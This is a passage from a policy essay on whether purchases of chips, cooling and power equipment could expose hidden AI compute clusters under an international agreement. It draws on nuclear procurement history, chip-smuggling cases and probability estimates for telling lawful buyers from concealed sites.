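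Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Few companies make AI chips, while a covert data centre may be hard to spot, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, servers around the world could send signals to each chip and time its replies to establish roughly where it is. This would fail if somebody extracted the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself, because other hardware could then answer in its place. Both methods also depend on stopping smugglers from diverting chips before they are registered.

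*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including these two. Seven would keep a register of where chips are, and six would track production. Only two would look for illegal chip trade, and only two would use financial intelligence. None of the comparison's categories specifically covers orders for cooling or power equipment. The comparison also suggests that finding hidden capacity is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as the clusters that matter get smaller.

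### How much power does a cluster need?

Analysts measure clusters in H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts (MW) of power.

Other estimates are higher because they count more equipment. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 MW. Nvidia's eight-chip server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, which brings the total to nearly 13 MW. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, and then 20 to 40 per cent for cooling and electrical losses at peak load. On those assumptions the site needs 17 to 20 MW. Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, at 1,246 MW and almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or a little over 8 MW for every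 10,000. So 10 MW is a reasonable round number for a modern cluster but too low for one built from H100s.

Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres cost about $30 billion per gigawatt, two thirds of it for computing equipment. At that rate, a 10 MW site would cost about $300 million. Allowing for inflation, this is comparable to the $100 million or $200 million that Khan was said to have charged Libya for its centrifuge plant.

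Plenty of sites use this much electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. That was probably an undercount, because it missed many company-run and Chinese sites. Companies have built many more data centres since. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also run day and night.

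Some proposed limits would apply to much smaller clusters. Of the eight proposals, one would start monitoring at 16 H100s, another at 10¹⁷ operations per second and a third at 10¹⁸. The last two thresholds are about 50 and 500 H100s, by Epoch AI's figure for the chip's speed. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container and draws about as much power as a mid-sized commercial building, so its cooling and power equipment would reveal almost nothing. The two proposals that set outright bans by speed put them at about 5,000 and 50,000 H100-equivalents, where cooling and power purchases are more useful for detection.

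### From AI chips to transformers

| Item | Ordinary buyers | What might separate an AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Cloud companies, AI developers, universities, carmakers | Operations per second, number of chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | Makers of AI chips | A large order from a firm not known to make chips |
| Fast network switches and cables | Cloud companies, scientific supercomputer centres | Bandwidth per chip |
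| Liquid cooling, chillers and cooling towers | Supercomputer centres, hospitals, hotels, factories | Heat load per rack or per square metre |
| Transformers and switchgear | Utilities, smelters, factories, cryptocurrency mines | Power rating for the size of the building |
| Generators and gas turbines | Hospitals, utilities, factories | Backup capacity compared with the normal load |

**Chips and memory.** AI chips are the best thing to watch because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors. It also dominates the packaging step that joins them to high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processors from sitting idle. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that memory. Investigators of Iraq or Libya did not have such a short list of suppliers to watch.

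Cluster builders get memory inside the finished chips, so a separate memory order suggests that someone is making chips. Such orders could matter in a country with its own chip industry. Epoch AI attributes all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of significant sales abroad. Someone building a hidden cluster in China could use these chips without ordering any processors from abroad, though the chip maker might still need to import memory.

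Buying the chips shows that a company is doing AI work but not that it is hiding anything. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. An order for 10,000 chips from an unknown company is more notable than the same order from Microsoft, but smaller customers are becoming more common. Nvidia told investors that customers other than those five companies led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026.

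US export rules set performance thresholds for chips much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group sets strength thresholds for aluminum, and they have the same weakness. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to comply. China imported H20s with the combined capacity of about 220,000 H100s before Washington required licences for them too in April 2025.

**Networking.** Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, so they need far more bandwidth than ordinary office or web servers. Scientific supercomputers need similar networks, so the equipment is less distinctive than the chips, but it can still show what a cluster is for. Scher and Thiergart suggest linking chips at high speed only in small groups, such as 128, with outside connections fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for large-scale training. A buyer who connects 10,000 chips at full speed probably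 wants to train models or run scientific simulations.

Orders for network switches may reveal more than the traffic the switches carry. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that training traffic stays inside the building, where outsiders can't observe it. But a buyer could spread the work over several sites, each of which would need a smaller order of network equipment. Scher and Thiergart think that clusters of around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run.

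**Cooling.** The newest AI servers pack so many chips into one rack that air cannot carry the heat away, so pipes bring liquid directly to the processors. An Nvidia rack with 72 chips gives off more than 100 kilowatts of heat, many times as much as an ordinary server rack. The coolant pipes and pumps for such racks are fairly distinctive, but supercomputer centres buy them too.

The equipment that releases the heat outdoors is much more common. At 10 MW, operators typically use rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. This equipment would be unusual only because the building could be so small. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower, compared with about 43 per cent of larger ones. A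 cluster with a tenth of that computing capacity can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

Epoch AI estimates a site's computing power from the number and size of its cooling units. Where another figure was available, the estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of it. An analyst with the order for the units could do a similar calculation, and would be less likely to misidentify them. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers in satellite images of a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, and its estimate of 1.5 gigawatts was far too high for the building. Neither images nor orders show what is producing the heat, and some data centres need no unusual cooling. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips without obvious fans outside.

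**Power.** Transformers change the voltage of the incoming supply, and switchgear controls and protects the circuits. Any large factory needs both, so an order for them is very weak evidence of a cluster. Their power rating matters only if it seems too high for the stated business, such as 10 MW for a small warehouse.

Backup generators are somewhat more useful. Data centre operators often buy enough to run the whole site during a power cut, whereas a cryptocurrency mine can shut down until the power returns. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the regular rows of generators along the walls of large data centres. But hospitals also need a lot of backup power, and Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres increasingly install too little backup capacity to cover their peak load.

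To avoid the electricity company's attention, an operator could generate power on site. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would defeat grid monitoring. But the operator would then have to buy turbines and fuel, which would leave other traces. Utilities and industrial firms buy the same turbines, so an analyst would need to know where the turbines went.

### How many chips can outsiders trace?

Using Epoch AI's ownership data, Koopmanschap and Barten found that identifiable companies own 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (about 78 per cent). They attribute another 1.12 million to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. These figures are probably H100-equivalents, not individual chips, because Epoch AI's total at the time was about 20 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much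 of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

The ownership figures come mainly from sales records. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts with the revenue that chip makers report and divides the chips among customers using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It is good evidence about the biggest buyers, who account for most of the spending, but poor evidence about smaller ones. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from the "Other" category. The error had inflated the category by about a million H100-equivalents, enough for a hundred 10 MW clusters, so a gap of that size in the records can be a bookkeeping mistake.

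Knowing the owner also doesn't reveal the location. Epoch AI uses news reports, building permits and satellite images to find data centres, and as of 3 December 2026 it estimated that it had located 46 per cent of global AI computing capacity. The true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent. Its estimated coverage has grown quickly, from about 15 per cent at 13 American sites in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* to 44 per cent at 86 sites by September 2026.

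Most of the computing capacity that Epoch AI has not located is probably in ordinary data centres that nobody has checked yet. Epoch AI's database is weakest for sites below 100 MW, and an inspector might be looking for a cluster of 10 MW. Such a cluster, with 10,000 H100-equivalents, would hold only about 0.05 per cent of the 20 million in the ownership data. Even if Epoch AI located 99 per cent of the world's capacity, the rest could contain 20 such clusters.

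### Smuggled chips

Chip smuggling is the closest current parallel to the nuclear purchasing networks. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Since then, smugglers have used many of the same methods as A.Q. Khan's network, including front companies and transshipment.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had long said there was no evidence of such smuggling, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time he had acknowledged it, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. In his written testimony, *Statement of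 Jensen Huang* (2026), he described new company software meant to detect smuggling but conceded that "no company alone" could stop it.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers approached the number from two directions:

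- **Diversion.** They added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing outside China, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted the total for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had noticed, and got about 530,000.
- **Resale.** They multiplied the estimated number of sellers on China's grey market by the estimated volume each handles, and got about 700,000.

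The result depends heavily on a guess about what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's middle value is 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the chips on the diversion side.

Other estimates are similar, but they are not fully independent. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on their figure to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also borrowed from their model for its resale estimate, so its count of diverted chips is the more useful check. CNAS (2025) also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock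 of around 100,000 H100s, but its researchers considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

The larger of the two big cases involves servers made by the American company Supermicro. US prosecutors accuse people who worked there of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to another company, which they say passed most of them on to China through brokers. According to the indictment, that company lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it was buying. Checking its other purchases might have revealed this much earlier, since a real cloud company would also have needed buildings, cooling and power.

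The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at the company's sites. Some of the other 50,000 could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not check, so the gap does not prove smuggling. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after that (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). These may have come through the server makers and distributors that handle many of Nvidia's sales. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

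Prosecutors and police have pursued other cases in 2026:

- The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes charges against the owner of a technology company over servers sent to China.
- Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* covers a prosecution involving one of Nvidia's newer chips.
- Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers.

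EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds that several American prosecutions have in common legitimate-looking companies, stops in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. But a chip supplier, unlike the Malaysian factory that made Libya's centrifuge parts, knows what the product is for and can be wrong only about who will end up with it.

Smuggled chips are also easier for outsiders to find after they arrive. Reselling them is legal inside China, so sellers advertise, and journalists have interviewed dozens of them. One told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Orders of this size suggest commercial buyers with fairly small clusters. A government hiding a large cluster from inspectors would have good reason to avoid the open market, so Epoch AI's figures on resale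 would be a poor guide to what it had bought.

Some Chinese developers use restricted chips without importing them. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott said the committee had seen reports of Chinese companies using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). US rules generally allow this. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. A developer who rents a cluster this way buys none of the equipment, so the purchase records lead only to the cloud company.

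## How could an analyst tell a hidden AI cluster from an ordinary buyer of the same equipment?

An analyst could seldom use power and cooling orders to tell a hidden AI cluster from a lawful data centre, because both need the same equipment. The orders can help rule out a factory or a cryptocurrency mine, but the analyst then has to learn whether anyone has declared the site, where its chips came from and what is inside.

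Suppose governments have agreed to declare large AI clusters, and a firm nobody has heard of orders transformers, switchgear and chillers for 100 MW. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW, so the site could run about 77,000 of them. Including cooling and electrical losses reduces that to roughly 50,000, but newer chips could provide the equivalent of 120,000 H100s. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, the finished site would cost about $3 billion, including $2 billion for computing equipment.

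### Four possible buyers

| Buyer | What else it would have to buy | What an analyst could check |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centre | AI servers, fast network switches, backup generators | The list of declared sites |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Mining machines, but little fast networking or backup power | Whether its mining output matches its electricity use |
| Factory | Production machinery and raw materials | Whether goods leave the site |
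| Undeclared AI cluster | The same as a declared data centre | Whether chips sold to someone else have gone missing |

A cryptocurrency mine is the easiest of these to confirm because, according to Baker and colleagues, outsiders can verify mining quickly and with near certainty from its results. An owner who claims to mine with 100 MW but can show only a tenth of the expected output would need to explain the shortfall. Factories are also fairly easy to recognise. A smelter, for example, needs ore and furnaces.

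No purchase distinguishes an undeclared data centre from a declared one. The buyer's obscurity isn't good evidence either, because lawful developers also hide their identities. Wisconsin Watch reports that Meta used two shell companies to secretly develop a $1 billion data centre in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin. Anonymity can help a developer get better deals on land and subsidies, according to Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026).

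Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) cites a survey of 31 data centre projects in Virginia, at least 25 of which involved nondisclosure agreements. At that rate, even if every hidden cluster used such agreements, finding one would raise the odds that a project was a hidden cluster by a factor of at most 31 ÷ 25, or about 1.2. The survey covered only Virginia and did not measure how often developers hide their names from equipment suppliers, which may be rarer.

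How long the secrecy lasts could be a better clue. Starting in December 2024, Louisiana officials signed agreements about a 300 MW site under the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". The state announced the project in May 2026, about a year before it could start running. A lawful developer usually needs permits and customers, so a site still anonymous while drawing 100 MW would be much stranger than an anonymous equipment order.

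### One order in a thousand

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one such order in 1,000 is for a hidden cluster. A cooling supplier then reports that the firm wants liquid cooling for AI servers at a site that is not on the list. Every hidden cluster would fit this report, and so would one ordinary buyer in 20, such as a lawful developer that has not yet filed its declaration. The report is 20 times as likely if the order is for a hidden cluster as if it is from an ordinary buyer. But among 1,000 orders, the report would fit the one hidden cluster and about 50 ordinary buyers, so the chance that this firm is hiding something is only about 2 per cent.

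Suppose shipping records also connect the firm to AI servers that disappeared from another company's stock, and that one ordinary buyer in 20 would show this sign too. If the two signs are independent, two or three of the 50 ordinary buyers remain, and the chance that the firm has a hidden cluster rises to 29 per cent.

The result is very different if the new evidence is a network supplier's report that the firm wants fast switches for the same site, because a lawful developer who is late with the paperwork needs both switches and cooling. If half of the 50 ordinary buyers fit this report, 25 remain and the chance is about 4 per cent. If all of them fit, the chance stays at 2 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same answers, provided that the analyst estimates how likely the switches are once the liquid cooling is known.

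| Share of such orders that are for hidden clusters | After one sign | After two independent signs | After two overlapping signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 29% | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 80% | 29% |
| 1 in 20 | 51% | 95% | 68% |

Nobody knows which row is right, because no agreement exists and so there is no record of violations to estimate from. Production figures give a rough ceiling on the number of hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million existing chips to remain untraced, enough to fill between 8 and 20 sites of this size. Nobody is likely to gather them all for that purpose, though a state that makes its own chips could add to the total. An analyst might start with a higher estimate for a country with a history of cheating. But, as with Iraq's tubes, a belief about what a government wants does not show what a given order is for.

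### Checks from the nuclear cases

Each of these checks responds to a mistake that analysts or governments made.

1. **Find the best innocent match first.** The US Army's analysts never compared Iraq's tubes with the rocket that used them. For the 100 MW order, the analyst should compare its size, location and delivery dates with every data centre, mine and factory planned nearby. Public lists are not enough, because the Louisiana project would have been missing from them for more than a year. Local officials may have to answer in confidence.

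2. **Ask engineers who know that use.** The CIA's contractors misjudged Iraq's pressure tests because they lacked data on rocket motors. Somebody who has built smelters could say whether one needs this much cooling. A data centre builder could say whether firms normally order transformers before they have a customer.

3. **Look for missing complementary purchases.** The agencies never saw Iraq order the end caps that its supposed centrifuges required. Here the largest missing item would be $2 billion of computing equipment. How much its absence proves depends on how often investigators would have noticed it. If they catch a quarter of such purchases, which is Epoch AI's middle guess for chip smuggling, finding none lowers the odds of a hidden cluster only by a quarter. The steel that North Korea seemed not to have bought is a warning against relying on this check alone.

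4. **Write down in advance what would disprove the suspicion.** The CIA treated Iraq's rocket explanation as a cover story, which left Iraq with no answer that could have helped it. Before contacting the firm, the analyst could record that mining output in line with the electricity bill would close the case, as would furnaces that use most of the power.

5. **Share the data with dissenters.** The Energy Department's specialists could not correct CIA papers that they had not seen. Those who doubt that the cluster is hidden should see the original orders and get enough time to argue that it is a lawful data centre. Suppliers may object, because the orders contain their customers' secrets.

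6. **Visit the site before acting.** In early 2003 inspectors were in Iraq and had found good evidence for the rocket explanation, but the United States invaded anyway. An inspector could quickly tell a server hall from a smelter. Finding out what the servers have been computing is much harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect states to learn only the broad shape of a rival's activity without its cooperation, such as its investments in computing or power.

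These checks mostly protect innocent buyers. They would not have exposed Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment plant, because nobody suspected the copper and iron orders. To avoid missing a cluster in the same way, some analysts should start from the cluster and work out how else a government could build one. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which satellites would miss. Few companies have built one, so a government might have to hire a company whose staff could reveal the project.

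### Where the nuclear comparison fails

**AI clusters are legal and common.** Few countries have enrichment plants, and each plant gets a great deal of attention, whereas companies build data centres all over the world and most large firms use them. A sign that would be alarming in a search for centrifuges may therefore be weak evidence in a search for AI clusters.

Unless a rule requires owners to declare AI clusters, being undeclared does not distinguish a cluster from any other data centre. By contrast, NPT members without nuclear weapons must report their nuclear material, so an unreported stock is a violation whatever its purpose. Krawec considers a similar inventory of data centre hardware sound in principle but hard to achieve soon, because it would need an international body with the power to require it.

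A strict rule could remove the need to determine the buyer's intent, which was the hardest question in the Iraqi case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted an agreement with such a rule. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), governments would have to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. An unmonitored 100 MW cluster would break the agreement even if its owner used it only to forecast the weather. Under the full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), governments would also assume that a developer who trained AI beyond the agreed limits without authorisation was aiming for superintelligence.

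**Chips are far more distinctive than power equipment.** Baker and colleagues rate high-end AI chips as relatively specialised, electricity as somewhat specialised in some cases, and water as not specialised. In the nuclear cases, even the rotor material had ordinary uses, but a steelworks has no use for 50,000 AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for chips made before the agreement began. Orders for power transformers would then mainly help inspectors find missing chips, because transformers have to be delivered to a physical site.

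**A state with its own heavy industry may buy nothing abroad.** Iraq had to import copper and much of its iron, but a large industrial country could make its own transformers and chillers. It might not need the grid either. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government could power a large site covertly. Foreign suppliers would have nothing to report, and intelligence agencies would depend on people inside the project or images of the site. Scher and Thiergart warn that some ways of detecting underground sites may not show whether one is a data centre or other construction.

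**A computing cluster leaves less evidence behind than a nuclear site.** *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. Inspectors found uranium particles at the site of Syria's reactor even though Israel had bombed the building and Syria had buried the remains. Computing leaves no such residue. If the owner removed the servers before a visit, inspectors might find only an empty hall with a very large electricity supply, which would be suspicious but would not show what had been there.

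### The cost of each mistake

A false accusation could expose a company's trade secrets, delay a project worth billions of dollars and make governments less willing to cooperate the next time. If governments accused every firm with a 2 per cent chance of hiding a cluster, nearly all of the accusations would be false. Governments acted on a false accusation against Iraq by going to war.

Missing a cluster could be worse, but how much worse depends on what its owner could do with it. A state that secretly trained a somewhat better chatbot would gain a commercial advantage, while a state that built an AI system able to design weapons, or a system that humans could not control, might do irreversible harm. MIRI expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, so it worries much more about missed clusters than someone who expects slow AI progress.

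Baker and colleagues describe several ways a government could respond to ambiguous evidence. It could ask for clarification, investigate the firm more closely, demand more intrusive checks, ask the other side to switch off its clusters for a time, or impose partial penalties. The more a response would harm an innocent firm, the better the evidence needs to be. If the odds that a buyer is hiding a cluster are about 1 to 50, a visit is worthwhile if missing a cluster would do more than 50 times as much harm as a needless inspection, which is easy to believe for a cluster this large. At the 29 per cent probability in the example, or odds of 1 to 2.5, a shutdown makes sense if missing a cluster would do more than 2.5 times as much harm as shutting a lawful site. But if inspectors can get in within days, it is better to send them first.

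There is a case for using procurement data only to prompt inspections. Baker and colleagues treat information from data centre suppliers as a supplement to stronger methods, because a determined government could get around it. The nuclear record also supports caution, since analysts who knew what a buyer had ordered were often wrong about what the buyer could build or when.

Others think governments may need to do more than inspect. Under MIRI's draft, a government would have five days to answer an inquiry. Credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could justify sanctions and, in extreme cases, cyber or military attacks on the facilities. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a dispute process meant to minimise unnecessary action of this kind. The case for going beyond inspection is strongest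 when waiting is dangerous and inspectors cannot get in. MIRI also argues that combining supplier audits, imagery, power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers would make large projects hard to hide. If that is right, governments should seldom have to act on purchases alone. Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident, and think nobody could completely rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

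Even on MIRI's view of the danger, transformer orders would be a poor reason for an attack. A 100 MW site is not a finished superintelligence, and bombing one in a nuclear-armed country could start a catastrophic war. MIRI's draft would limit force to emergencies or cases where states had exhausted the alternatives. Tens of thousands of missing chips traced to the same site would be much stronger evidence, and could justify stopping further chip sales to the owner before inspectors arrived. Sales could resume if the owner turned out to be innocent.

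A refusal to admit inspectors is harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues note that governments could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they have in nuclear nonproliferation. But an honest company might refuse for fear of losing its trade secrets, so a refusal is better evidence if the inspection rules protect those secrets. Under MIRI's draft, an executive council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve these inspections by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own site. The other would then have to decide what to do based on its own intelligence, including what it knew about the purchases.
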